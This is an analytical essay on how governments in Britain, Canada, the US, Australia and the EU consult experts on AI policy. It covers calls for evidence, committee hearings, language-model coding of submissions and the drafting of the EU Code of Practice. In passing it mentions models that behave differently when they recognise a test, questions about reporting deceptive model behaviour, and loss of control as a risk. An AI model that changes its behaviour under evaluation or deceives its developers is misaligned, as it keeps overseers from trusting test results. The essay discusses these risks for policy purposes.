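A government can use a comment without acknowledging it. In July 2024, the NTIA advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not to restrict them for the time being. This was roughly what the anonymous commenters wanted, as they had argued strongly for open AI systems. The agency may have followed the comments or reached the same view independently. Aaronson and Moreno measured whether the government showed its reasoning, which matters for trust but is different from whether the comments influenced its decision.

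They also judge the calls as exercises in public participation, even though a ministry may mainly want evidence. They criticise all three governments because less than 1% of the population replied. In the United States, 1% would have meant over three million comments, far more than a government needs to find out whether releasing a model's weights helps attackers.

Three cases are also too few to explain why results differed. The NTIA asked open questions, Colombia presented a draft, and Australia published a discussion paper alongside meetings with the minister. The length of the comment period, the publicity and the political mood differed too. Aaronson and Moreno suspect that Australia's Robodebt scandal, then in the news, made people more willing to respond. The study covers only governments that publish comments, so it excludes more secretive governments, which may do worse.

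In keeping with their focus on citizens, they want governments to teach people about AI, hold regular online town halls, recruit celebrities to promote calls and make sure that marginalised groups can take part. Celebrity promotion would bring in many more replies, though probably few from people who have tested a frontier model. They also suggest that governments provide a permanent contact to answer questions and that officials show how they responded to submissions, which would help with experts as well.

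### Why academics don't reply

An academic who answers a call does unpaid work for an uncertain result. Universities promote people mostly for publications, grants and teaching, rather than for submissions to ministries. Britain rewards influence on policy to some extent. In the 2021 Research Excellence Framework, which helps decide how much public research money each university gets, impact outside academia counted for 25% of the score. But each department submits only a few case studies, and it has to show that the research changed something, so having replied to a call for evidence isn't enough.

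Governments could make responding more rewarding for academics, with almost no extra effort, by naming the submissions they used. An academic can show her university a government response that cites her work, as Australia's did in 2024, but gains little from showing one that reports only that "some respondents raised concerns". She also has reason to doubt that her submission will have much influence. Across OECD countries, only 32% of people think their government would be likely to adopt opinions given in a public consultation, according to a survey that Aaronson and Moreno cite.

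Timing also makes it harder for academics to respond. The data regulation call ran from mid-July to 9 September 2026, almost entirely within the British universities' summer break. Academics have no lectures then, but many are away, and the people who approve an institution's reply may be too. The AI Growth Lab call was open for 11 weeks, from 21 October 2025 to 7 January 2026, but the last part fell over Christmas. *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), a Homecare Association notice dated 16 March, gave the deadline for a parliamentary call on AI and work as 3 April, which was Good Friday.

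Academics can share the work by submitting a pooled response. Responsible AI UK (2026), a national network of researchers, invited the lead investigators and co-investigators on all the projects it funds to contribute to its response on the Growth Lab. Its staff combined the contributions and dated the response 7 January, the day the call closed. They apparently worked on it over the holiday, since the footnotes say they accessed the call on 16 December and one project's website on 7 January.

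The network sent DSIT a response that few individual academics would have had time to write. It answered the questions one by one and cited research that the department had left out. One legal scholar had found that governments often politicise regulatory experiments, end them early and evaluate them poorly. Other researchers had warned that companies could exploit a badly designed sandbox. The network also argued that some barriers are misunderstandings of the law. Organisations often protect fully anonymised data as if it were personal data, though British data protection law doesn't require this. A helpline might fix that problem more cheaply than suspending the law.

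The network's clearest criticism was that the proposal gave no role to the people on whom companies would test the products. It wanted the government to involve them from the start and never to relax laws on human rights, equality, workers' protection or consumer safety. DSIT had already said it intended to protect most of these, so the two disagreed mainly about who would supervise the trials and judge whether they had worked.

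A pooled response can hide disagreement, but the network reported that its researchers' views on whether the lab would make it easier to develop or adopt AI ranged from no effect to somewhat easier. It suggested that the name "Growth Lab" had confused people who knew the idea as a regulatory sandbox. It didn't say how many researchers held each view, so officials couldn't tell whether the group was evenly split or had one dissenter.

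Researchers also have their own interests. The network recommended that university researchers be eligible to take part in the lab and that the government explicitly invite companies founded by academics. This may be good advice, but officials should read it as they would a trade association's request on behalf of its members.

### Publishing a draft with the call

The Growth Lab call covered several sectors and left most of the design open. DSIT had taken a narrower approach to AI security in *Cyber security of AI* (2024), which proposed a voluntary code of practice and a plan to turn it into a global standard. DSIT published the draft code with surveys and literature reviews, so respondents could check the wording against the evidence.

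Specialists can give precise answers when they have a draft to comment on. For example, a security researcher reading an instruction for developers to "test the model before release" can point out that someone may alter the model afterwards, and suggest "before release and after every major update". An official can paste that wording into the next version. A general question about how to make AI secure would produce an essay that someone would then have to turn into rules.

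The department opened the call on 15 May. On 24 May, two days after the Prime Minister called a general election, it extended the deadline to 9 August, probably because of the election. A different party was in government when the call closed.

The new government published its response and the final code on 31 January 2025, nearly six months after the deadline for responses. About four in five respondents had supported the two-part plan. The final code added a 13th principle, on safely disposing of data and models at the end of their use. ETSI, a European standards body, based a technical specification on the code in April 2025 and followed it with a full European Standard by early 2026.

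Anyone can compare the draft with the final code to see what changed, although the comparison doesn't show who asked for each change. Colombia also published a draft, but its final version is almost the same, so publishing a draft doesn't ensure that a government will act on the responses it receives.

The narrow call also had a drawback. DSIT had already decided that the code would be voluntary, so the draft encouraged people to improve the clauses rather than ask whether companies would follow them. Four in five respondents supported the code, but that doesn't show whether companies would follow it, and some respondents presumably liked it because it was voluntary. Officials who publish a draft should therefore also ask whether the whole approach is wrong.

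### Written evidence and hearings in Parliament

Parliamentary committees also issue calls for evidence, but they can question witnesses afterwards. A witness who writes that a company's tests are inadequate may have to explain why in public an hour before the company replies. Parliamentary privilege protects evidence that a committee accepts, so nobody can sue the witness over it in a British court. Former employees of AI companies told MPs about contractual restrictions and financial pressures that discourage staff from speaking out, according to SCL, the Society for Computers & Law. Privilege is valuable to these witnesses, but many of the companies are American, and a foreign court may not respect it.

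The Joint Committee on Human Rights, with members from both Houses, ran its AI inquiry in the traditional way. It launched the inquiry in July 2025 and closed its written call in September, according to a UK Parliament transcript. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), records over 70 written submissions and ten hearings. Karen Yeung, a law professor, was the committee's special adviser. The committee published the report on 14 September 2026, about 14 months after the inquiry began, and admitted that there had been many high-profile developments since it finished taking evidence.

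This pace suited legal questions better than it would suit frontier AI, because answers to legal questions go out of date slowly. The committee could also draw on an unusually wide range of witnesses, including senior academics, campaigners, technology companies and regulators.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began its inquiry into AI safety with a hearing on 13 October 2026, rather than a general call for written evidence. It planned to issue narrow calls as particular questions arose, and to keep the inquiry open so that it could return to subjects and check what the government had done.

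The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its invitations to Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic three weeks before the hearing. *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) lists some possible questions, such as whether the law should require safety testing before release and whether companies would accept compulsory reporting of deceptive behaviour by their models. The companies had time to prepare, and outsiders could later check whether they had answered.

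*AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists 11 witnesses in three one-hour panels. The first panel included Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta sent heads of policy, who can commit a company to a position, but a scientist could have said more about how its tests work. None of the witnesses is listed with a university post.

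The committee agreed its report, *Guardrails for growth*, on 10 November, four weeks after the hearing, and published it on 18 November. It could move this quickly partly because it relied on oral evidence; the list of published written evidence takes up one page. The hearing had also given MPs admissions they could use directly. According to SCL, developers promised not to release unsafe models, but it emerged that they apply different safety thresholds and decide for themselves whether they have met them.

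The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee used footnotes to link its claims to numbered answers in the transcripts. It cites the answers to questions 6, 7, 13, 16 and 23 for its judgement that frontier AI is advancing faster than anyone can manage the risks. The low numbers suggest that these answers came from the first panel, which was the most critical of the companies. Readers can check whether the answers support the claim, which they can't do with the government's summary of its 2023 workshops.

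Academics did influence the report, through an earlier inquiry. On 14 April 2026 the Business and Trade Committee, as it was then called, questioned Neil Lawrence and Wendy Hall, both professors of computer science, about AI and the workforce. Seven months later the committee cited that session to support its view that Britain could become a leading exporter of AI assurance, the business of checking that AI systems are safe. A submission that isn't mentioned in the first report may still be useful, because committees can draw on evidence from earlier inquiries.

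With its November report, the committee issued the inquiry's first narrow call for evidence, asking how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety and security in 2027, when it holds the G20 presidency. The committee also wanted ministers to publish their objectives for the presidency within three months. The timing looked sensible, since the government had not yet announced what it would seek.

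Twelve days later, Andy Burnham did so, proposing a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers report risks and incidents, independent experts check how developers manage the risks, and AI serves the public good. AISI would publish details of new standards before the next G20 meeting, according to 10 Downing Street. Researchers answering the committee's call now have a specific plan to criticise. The third guardrail, for instance, does not specify who would choose the independent experts or what would happen if a company refused to let them in.

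## Analysing the responses and reporting back

When a call closes, officials have to turn hundreds or thousands of submissions into a few pages for the minister. She will probably never open most of the originals, so the people who write the summary largely determine what she learns from the consultation. Outsiders can judge how good the summary is only if the ministry publishes its method along with the results.

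### From submissions to a published reply

Suppose a ministry has asked whether developers should have to let outsiders test frontier models before release, and 600 people and organisations have replied.

Officials first look for duplicates, because campaigns often give supporters a letter to send. Tran and colleagues, in their study of American comments on AI, compared every pair of comments within the same call and counted any two that were more than 90% alike as duplicates. For example, an artist and the owner of a small animation business sent almost the same complaint about copyright. The researchers deleted such copies because they added no new information. A ministry should keep one copy, note how many people sent it and read anything that individual senders added.

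Officials then classify the respondents by type of organisation, expertise and source of funding. They need a written rule for each category, because without one, two teams can sort the same people differently. This probably happened with the individuals who answered Australia's 2023 call.

To code the answers, officials attach short labels to passages, such as "opposes compulsory testing" or "fears that testers will leak the model". Two people label the same sample separately, compare their results and rewrite any label they understood differently before coding the rest. It helps to record positions and the reasons for them separately. A start-up may oppose compulsory testing because of its cost and a security researcher because of leaks, and the ministry would need different changes to satisfy each.

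Someone with the right training also has to open the sources behind any claim that could affect the decision, and check whether each source exists and supports the claim, who paid for it and which models it covers. One study that Tran and colleagues cite found that opponents of American tobacco rules relied more than supporters did on sources that lacked peer review or had conflicts of interest.

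A summary organised by common themes will leave out an argument that only one respondent made, even if it is important. For example, one researcher among the 600 may point out that the planned test won't work because some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Officials therefore need a separate list of arguments that would change the decision if they were right, however few people made them.

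Finally, the ministry publishes the submissions, apart from confidential material, and explains what it did with them. It could use a table like this one, whose entries are invented.

| Argument | Who made it | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers could leak the model | 14 respondents, including 3 security researchers | Accepted | Testers will work on secure government computers |
| Small developers can't afford the tests | 52 companies and trade associations | Partly accepted | The rule will cover only the largest models |
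| Models may behave differently during tests | 1 university researcher | Not yet decided | The government AI institute will report in May |
| The government should ban frontier models | 240 copies of one letter and 9 other respondents | Rejected | The minister believes testing can manage the risk |

A researcher who reads the table can see that somebody understood her argument, and can object if the reason given is wrong. In 2025, an expert group in California published the changes it had made to its draft report on frontier AI, but none of the three governments that Aaronson and Moreno studied explained its decisions in this much detail.

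### Counting opinions and weighing evidence

Counting mentions is a reasonable way to summarise opinions. If 70% of the developers who reply oppose a rule, the ministry has learned how common opposition is among respondents, but not among developers who didn't reply.

Evidence doesn't add up in the same way. Fifty submissions that cite the same experiment give the ministry only one experiment, and repeated citation doesn't make a badly run experiment more reliable. A study can also get many mentions because its sponsor publicised it well. In the American comments, Tran and colleagues found 3,817 cases of organisations citing their own work, and 38 commenters accounted for 54.8% of them. Counting citations would have given those commenters more weight for citing themselves.

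A better approach is to list each source once, identify the strongest evidence for and against each claim, and check whether separate teams reached the same result. Counting mentions is still useful when each one is a new observation. If 40 hospitals independently discover and report the same fault in a diagnostic system, the ministry has 40 pieces of evidence.

### Canada's October sprint

Canada's industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), used language models to analyse its largest ever public consultation. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, wanted advice for a new national AI strategy. From 1 to 31 October 2025, anyone could answer an online survey of 26 questions under eight themes, from research and talent to security.

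Solomon also appointed a task force of 28 people to consult their networks and write reports. ISED's *AI Strategy Task Force* lists four members for safe AI and public trust: a dean of engineering, the chief AI officer of the Canadian AI company Cohere, the head of a research centre on media and democracy, and a law and business student. Many of the other members ran or advised companies. Some members wrote more than one report, and the task force delivered 32 in total.

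More than 11,300 people and organisations took part in the survey and gave over 64,600 answers, according to ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), the department's summary of the responses. This is an average of fewer than six answers each, so most participants must have skipped most of the questions. About 13% (roughly 1,470) identified as academics or researchers, but ISED did not report their views separately.

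Besides the survey responses, ISED received close to 300 policy papers and letters from individuals, academics, businesses, government bodies and non-government organisations, but it did not summarise those from individuals or academics. Academics who sent a detailed paper instead of filling in the survey would therefore not find their arguments reported.

The department first used SimpleSurvey, a Canadian survey tool, to pick out keywords, topics and sentiment. It then built what it called a classification pipeline with four language models: Cohere's Command A, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Google's Gemini Flash. The models cleaned the answers and sorted them into themes and subthemes, and human reviewers checked the results at several stages. The department processed the task force's reports the same way, and took some of the summary's wording directly from the models'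 output.

ISED justified the method mainly by its speed, claiming that the models had allowed "thorough, unbiased reporting" months faster than traditional methods. It had also consulted outside research experts, who suggested a way to use the task force's reports to search for important minority opinions. The trade publication The Wire Report said in *Canadians concerned about AI’s impact on environment, children* (2026) that the government had "quietly released" the results on 3 February, about three months after the survey closed. The government also put the raw survey answers and the experts' reports on its open data portal.

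The published percentages need careful reading. ISED's web page *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy* gives the share of participants from technology as 35%, without mentioning that only 1,860 people, about one in six, had named their sector. The fuller summary includes this number, but its sector counts add up to more than 1,860, so people could evidently choose more than one sector.

### Objections to the process

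Some critics refused to take part. In *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy* (2025), an open letter dated 6 November, campaigners and academics asked the government to extend the deadline to 2 February, make the task force more representative and rewrite the survey, which they argued used leading language and put business first. Attard-Frost, in *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, says the letter had over 150 signatories.

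The questions partly support the complaint about business. Seven of the 26 concerned selling AI or building bigger Canadian AI companies, while three concerned safe systems and public trust. One asked what would help the country's AI champions to "own the podium". But the survey also included an open question about what regulations were necessary, which critics could have answered.

In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, the Canadian law professor Scassa criticised the deadline more broadly, arguing that short consultations favour people with time and resources over small organisations and people with heavy workloads. The task force's one-month deadline also proved unrealistic, and its reports appeared only in February, but the government did not extend the public's deadline. The task force at first had no Black members, despite the risk of racial bias in AI systems. The government hurriedly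 added a Black law student after Black academics complained.

The boycott weakened the data by removing some of the best-informed critics. OpenMedia, a digital rights group, said in its *AI Strategy Consultation 30 Day National Sprint submission* that the sprint fell far short of a serious consultation, but sent its views anyway.

Several of the letter's signatories organised a rival People's Consultation on AI and gave local groups a guide to holding their own discussions. The rival consultation received 65 submissions, according to Future of Good's *People’s Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds*. Khoo (2026), in *Submissions from the People's Consultation on AI*, sent them to the Prime Minister and other ministers on 30 March, almost two months after the official summary. In one submission, the Canadian Muslim Lawyers Association called for compulsory human rights assessments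 of public sector AI systems. The official consultation received 11,300 responses, but the difference in numbers doesn't show which exercise produced the better arguments.

### Disagreements over the summary

The main objection to the results was that the government had made people seem to agree when they did not. In *An Illusion of Consensus*, Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, described putting all 32 expert reports into the AI tools ChatGPT and Perplexity and asking for the main themes and disagreements. Geist found that the experts had been much blunter than the government's summary. They repeatedly wrote that Canada's problem was turning research into products, whereas ISED presented every theme as an equal priority. They also disagreed about regulation, with some wanting rules quickly and others fearing that broad rules would slow Canadian companies down in an attempt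 to control technology made elsewhere.

Geist's method has some of the weaknesses he criticised. He didn't report checking the chatbots' summaries against human coding, and he asked the chatbots for disagreements, which would make disagreements more prominent in their answers. He also overstated one omission when he wrote that the summary contained nothing about slow government purchasing. ISED did mention "risk-averse purchasing behaviours" and the need to cut administrative burdens.

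People who read the reports themselves support his main point. BetaKit (2026), a Canadian technology news site, read nearly 350 pages of the task force's advice and described it as a "fractured but urgent road map". In BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation*, Jaxson Khan, a former adviser at ISED, said the experts often agreed on the problems but not on how to solve them.

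BetaKit also criticised the lack of numbers. ISED wrote that respondents "strongly emphasized" the need for AI talent, but didn't say how many did so or who they were. The main conclusions resembled what Solomon and the Prime Minister, Mark Carney, had already advocated. Without counts, readers can't tell whether this is because many people agreed with Solomon and Carney or because the questions or the summary steered the results.

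Scassa found calls for "meaningful regulation", penalties and strict liability scattered through the summary, but saw mostly softer measures, such as certification and audits, in its conclusion. She called this a "rather convenient consensus" around where the government was probably heading. However, the conclusion does include strict liability laws, in a sentence about security, and ISED listed risk-based regulation among the key themes in its introduction. The government did report that people wanted regulation, but made this easy to miss.

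Attard-Frost, a political scientist at the University of Alberta, raised concerns about how ISED handled personal data. The department did not let respondents opt out of having a language model process their answers, and three of the four models came from American companies. ISED called the pipeline "internal" without explaining whether any data had left the country. Consultations on AI safety carry a further risk, because a submission might describe a dangerous weakness in one of the models that officials use to read it. Officials should keep such submissions out of commercial systems. They should also avoid using a company's model to summarise advice from that company's staff, as ISED apparently did when it used Cohere's Command A to help analyse the reports of a task force that included the company's chief AI officer.

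The critics could make many of these points only because the government had published so much. Geist wrote as though the experts' reports were public but the survey answers weren't, whereas Scassa reported that both were on the portal. She wanted immediate publication to become standard practice because it had spared people months of freedom of information requests.

### Checking a model against human coders

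A ministry can test a language model's coding of responses by having people code a sample first, without seeing the model's answers. In an invented example, two officials read 200 randomly chosen responses and agree that 20 of them argue that testers could leak an AI model. The language model then codes the same 200, and the ministry compares the results.

| | People found the argument | People didn't find it | Total |
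|---|---|---|---|
| Model found it | 15 | 9 | 24 |
| Model didn't find it | 5 | 171 | 176 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The model's labels match the people's on 186 of the 200 responses, or 93%, but a program that never found the argument would score 90%, because only 20 of the responses contain it. Recall and precision are more informative. Recall is the share of real cases that the model found, here 15 of 20, or 75%. Precision is the share of the model's findings that were correct, here 15 of 24, or 62.5%. Researchers often combine the two into an F1 score, which is 1 when both are perfect and about 0.68 in this example.

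ISED reported "at least a 90% success rate" in sorting responses into categories. It didn't say how it defined success, how many answers people had checked or whether the rate was lower for rare arguments. A 10% error rate would put about 6,460 answers in the wrong category. Random errors may hardly affect the common themes, but they could hide an argument that only a few dozen people made. In 2025, officials in Britain tried a similar tool, Consult, on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures and compared its results with their own analysis of the same responses.

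Tran and colleagues published a more useful check of their own work. Four people first marked citations in six comments to test how well they agreed. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and reaches 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.71 for where a citation began and ended and 1.00 for its type. They then marked another 101 comments by hand and compared their markings with those of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model found 89.6% of the sentences containing a citation (recall), and 81.9% of the sentences it flagged did contain one (precision). It did worse at identifying authors' affiliations, scoring 0.699 on F1, which combines recall and precision.

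These scores probably overstate how well a model would do in a typical consultation, since a citation is easier to spot than an argument. The choice of cases also affects the result. Tran and colleagues used another model, Claude Opus 5, to sort 2,714 sources that simple rules couldn't classify. They kept only the 1,355 classifications in which the model reported high confidence and coded the rest by hand. They checked 623 of the classifications they kept, and 620 (99.5%) were right. That rate doesn't cover the harder half, so an official who quoted it for the whole set would mislead the minister.

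A random sample is also a poor test of how well the model detects rare arguments. If 1% of responses contain a particular argument, a sample of 200 will include about two examples. Officials could instead have people read every specialist submission in full and use the model for the rest. With only 600 responses, having people read them all is probably simplest.

A summary can be unfair even when the coding is perfect, because somebody still chooses what to include. Officials can check it by tracing a sample of its claims back to the submissions, and by looking in it for some of the submissions' strong arguments. ISED could also have sent its account of the expert reports to the 28 people who wrote them and asked what it had got wrong.

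### What Canada's strategy used

Solomon had planned to release the strategy by the end of 2025 but postponed it because of the number of submissions, even though the language models may have saved months of reading. Carney launched it on 4 June 2026, seven months after the survey closed.

The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026) presented the strategy as the product of "extensive national consultations". In the foreword to the Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), Solomon wrote that it reflects participants' "voices", but he didn't connect any measure to a submission. Comparing the summary of responses with the strategy gives a rough idea of which input made it into the strategy.

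| What ISED reported that people wanted | What the government promised |
|---|---|
| AI education for everyone | Free basic training for all Canadians |
| Computing power under Canadian control | A supercomputer by 2031 and more access for small companies |
| Certification and independent audits | A certification programme and $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, partly to evaluate models |
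| Risk-based regulation | New privacy and online safety laws, but no law specifically for AI |
| Consent and payment when AI uses creators' work | $50 million to help creators use AI |

As in Australia, the government more readily accepted advice to spend money or adopt voluntary measures than advice to create new legal duties. *CIPPIC's Initial Analysis of Canada's AI Strategy*, from a Canadian internet law clinic, shows the same pattern in more detail. The clinic compared the strategy with 31 recommendations it had made to Parliament and marked 15 as missing. The strategy covered most of the clinic's advice on innovation and skills, but not its advice on liability for harm or on binding rules for the government's own use of AI. A match doesn't show that the clinic persuaded anyone, since many others had recommended the same things.

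The government had reasons for avoiding an AI law. Solomon had said from the start that the previous government had "over-indexed" on regulation. Geist (2026), in *AI for All, Details to Follow*, thought the government was justified in dropping a law like the European Union's, because few countries had copied that model and the EU had struggled to apply it. He found it harder to understand why the government hadn't required companies to disclose more, such as which works they had used to train their models. He also approved of the government's choices on open-source AI and creators.

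Others were harsher. Citizen Lab's *Canada Finally Has a National AI Strategy. Experts Hate It* (2026) quotes Cynthia Khoo, the researcher who had sent ministers the People's Consultation submissions. She thought the strategy paid little attention to human rights and was "not a strategy".

Solomon had expressed his view of regulation before the sprint. The consultation may have made no difference on that question, or he may have read the arguments for a law and found them weak. The government could have settled this by publishing the strongest case it received for risk-based regulation and explaining why it disagreed.

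### The evidence in American comments

Canada's summary does not show how much evidence the submissions contained. Tran and colleagues measured this for the United States in November 2026. They searched the Federal Register for AI-related terms and, from 208 results, selected 40 proposed rules and requests for information from ten agencies. They included only calls that were strongly related to AI and had led to a government response, such as a report or guidance.

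These calls attracted 13,698 comments. The researchers removed 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, because earlier work suggested that such comments seldom have much substance, and then removed duplicates and unreadable files. The remaining 2,664 are therefore the longer and more formal comments. Filtering by length is sensible for a study of citations, but a ministry shouldn't do the same, because a security researcher may need only one paragraph to explain why a proposed safeguard fails.

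Longer comments contain more citations, so Tran and colleagues used a statistical model that adjusted for comment length, differences between calls and organisations that comment often. A typical business comment had about four citations. University comments had 2.4 times as many, civil society comments 2.3 times and trade association comments 1.7 times. The difference was greatest for research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often as businesses.

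Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual companies did, which suggests that companies leave detailed legal argument to the associations that represent them. Officials who want to understand the industry's case should read both kinds of submission.

Preprints made up 41.9% of the research citations. This is close to the share a separate study found in AI policy documents, which rose from 5% in 2015 to 40% in 2024. After allowing for other differences, no type of commenter relied on preprints significantly more than another. Officials who exclude unreviewed papers would therefore lose much of the evidence cited by every type of commenter.

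More than half of the 779 commenters in the self-citation analysis cited their own organisation's work at least once. The 38 who did so most included 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations, so the practice isn't confined to one sector. In Tran and colleagues' table, 40.3% of the research works that universities cited were their own, compared with 15.6% for businesses, which contradicts their statement elsewhere that businesses refer most often to their own research. When businesses did cite their own works, 64.1% were preprints, compared with 38.5% for universities. An official might ask an independent specialist to read those preprints before relying on them.

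All of this measures the evidence people supplied, not their influence. Tran and colleagues didn't examine why commenters cited a source, so a paper cited only to be rejected counts the same as one that supports the argument. They also couldn't see what the agencies did with the citations. A business that cites four sources in a short comment may have more effect than a university that cites ten, especially if the business's staff also meet the officials.

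### Did the comments change anything?

Alexander Love, a scholar of public administration, studied influence more directly by analysing 854 American federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. Roughly two-thirds of agency citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Tran and colleagues report that agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies do this to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping their freedom to decide.

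A researcher whose comment appears in a final rule therefore can't be sure that it changed the rule. But Love's result doesn't show that agencies ignore two-thirds of what they hear. Some of those comments may have supported the draft, and others may have been wrong. A comment could also affect the explanation that accompanies a rule, the guidance on how to follow it or how the agency enforces it. For the remaining third, the comment may not have caused the change in the text, since the agency may have planned it already.

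Other research has produced mixed results. According to Tran and colleagues, the political scientist Susan Webb Yackee and others found that agencies respond to both the number and content of comments, and that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. Studies that use computers to compare large numbers of comments with the final text have found at most a weak link between them. Mass campaigns of identical letters seem to have little measurable effect.

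If businesses cite the least evidence of any type of organisation and still have the most influence, something other than citations must be helping them. Applying this to AI is a guess, because the studies of influence mostly cover other subjects and many of the AI consultations haven't led to any regulation.

Governments could make the influence of submissions much easier to study by recording it as it happens. An official who changes a clause because of a submission can take a minute to note the submission's number next to the change, since the reason may be impossible to reconstruct two years later.

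### Britain's white paper

Britain gave a fuller written reply than Canada, but it still hasn't introduced the law that some people wanted. On 29 March 2023, the Conservative government published a white paper that asked existing regulators, such as those for medicines and finance, to apply five principles to AI: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a way to challenge harmful decisions. The government didn't plan to make the principles legally binding at first, though it expected to give regulators a duty to consider them later. The consultation ran for 12 weeks, until 21 June, and drew more than 400 written responses.

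The government replied on 6 February 2024, almost 33 weeks after the consultation closed, rather than the recommended 12. An annex summarised the answers to each group of questions and then gave the government's position. Respondents could see what the government had decided about their subject, but they usually couldn't tell whose arguments had influenced the decision.

The government kept its voluntary approach. It gave regulators £10 million to improve their knowledge of AI and asked some of them to publish their plans by 30 April. But it went clearly further than the white paper by accepting that the most capable general-purpose models would probably need binding rules eventually, once governments understood the risks better.

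The consultation may have contributed to that change, but since June 2023 the government had also held the Bletchley Park summit and created the AI Safety Institute, and companies had released more capable models. Comparing the white paper with the reply cannot separate the consultation's effect from the effects of these other events.

Labour won the general election in July 2024 after promising binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that month, which sets out the government's plans for Parliament, the government said it would seek to establish appropriate legislation. In November 2026, the renamed AI Security Institute still depended on voluntary agreements to test models, and a Commons committee was asking the government for an AI safety and security bill.

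## Appointing expert drafting groups and standing panels

In most of the cases so far, officials wrote the policy and experts commented on it. A government can also ask experts to write it, which is a different job from answering questions. Suppose a ministry asks a security researcher how long outsiders need to test a frontier model before release. She can reply that a few weeks would catch most of the problems she knows about, but some would take months. If the ministry asks her to write the rule, she has to set the testing period, decide which models are exempt, and defend both choices to a company's lawyer and to a campaigner who wants longer tests.

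An expert appointed to a drafting group will probably write a more workable rule than an official would. But she will also be making an unelected judgment about how much delay a given amount of safety is worth.

A standing panel mostly answers questions, though a law can give it powers such as the right to prompt an investigation. Australia's temporary expert group advised on guardrails that officials then wrote, and the members of Canada's task force wrote separate reports. As a result, neither government received a single text that its experts had negotiated clause by clause.

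### Setting up the group

The government should state in the mandate what text it wants, who will use it and what is already settled. If it asks experts to "write safety rules for AI", they must also choose the purpose of the rules, and they may spend most of their time arguing about it. The government can leave that choice to the legislature by asking the experts instead to "describe the tests that would satisfy section 12 of the Act".

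The government then decides how to find members. An open call for applicants reaches as widely as an open call for evidence, but sorting the applications can take most of a year. Direct appointment is quicker but draws on a narrower range of candidates. With either method, officials can choose the mix of disciplines by considering the text they need written. A testing code needs people who have tested frontier models, a lawyer who can write an enforceable duty, someone who studies how people are harmed in practice, and someone who knows what a small company can afford. About a dozen people can write together, but a larger body has to split into small teams.

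Candidates should declare their interests before the government announces their names, because removing a member later is embarrassing and officials will be tempted to overlook a problem.

Publishing the first draft while it is still rough lets respondents change its structure as well as its wording. Later drafts should show what changed and why. The government also has to say at the start who can alter the text after the experts finish. If a minister can edit it without telling anyone, sentences the experts didn't write will carry their authority. It is better for the minister to accept the text, reject it or send it back, and to publish the reasons.

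### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, to document them and respect copyright. Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", must also evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A model normally falls into this group if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Act provides for a voluntary code of practice to fill in the details of how to meet these requirements.

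The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, invited people to take part on 30 July 2024. It formed four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, systemic risk assessment, technical safeguards, and companies' internal governance. According to the European Commission, the AI Office appointed the chairs and vice-chairs from independent experts who had applied. These 13 people did the drafting. Nine worked or studied at universities, including Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the technical safeguards group. Most of the others came from research institutes and think tanks.

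Everyone else could comment in the meetings or in writing within two weeks. The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), which announced the final text on 10 July, gives the number of participants as over 1,000. A closing message to participants, which the picture agencies' association CEPIC published, gives a higher figure of more than 1,400 stakeholders, and also reports 18 meetings and over 1,600 written responses.

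That is an average of more than 500 responses to each draft, for 13 people who also had other jobs. The second draft appeared only five weeks after the first, and the comment period took up part of that time. The experts can't have weighed every response carefully in that time, though many responses presumably made the same points. In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Kai Zenner (2025), an adviser in the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, credits the vice-chairs with much of the Code's success and praises their practical expertise and the "countless hours" they put in.

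Early drafts of the safety chapter required every signatory to assess large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, alongside risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The third draft moved discrimination to a list of additional risks for companies to consider. The final chapter names four risks that signatories must always assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but have more discretion over any they find.

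The experts also cut the number of safety commitments from 16 in the third draft to 10 in the final text, partly by merging them. The final text asks companies to have independent outsiders evaluate a model unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the company searches for qualified evaluators and can't find any. The second exception is realistic while there are few qualified evaluators, but it gives companies little reason to help increase the number.

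The European Commission's *Third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* describes separate "Provider Workshops" for AI companies alongside the working groups. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which monitor lobbying, complained that the workshops gave the regulated companies privileged access to the people writing the rules. Civil society groups also objected to the demotion of discrimination and other risks to fundamental rights.

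In the workshops, companies could explain why a proposed test would take three months or reveal a security weakness, which they wouldn't do in front of several hundred people, some of them from competitors. But the other participants couldn't correct anything the companies said. The AI Office could have reduced this problem by publishing a summary of each workshop, without the trade secrets, before the next round of comments.

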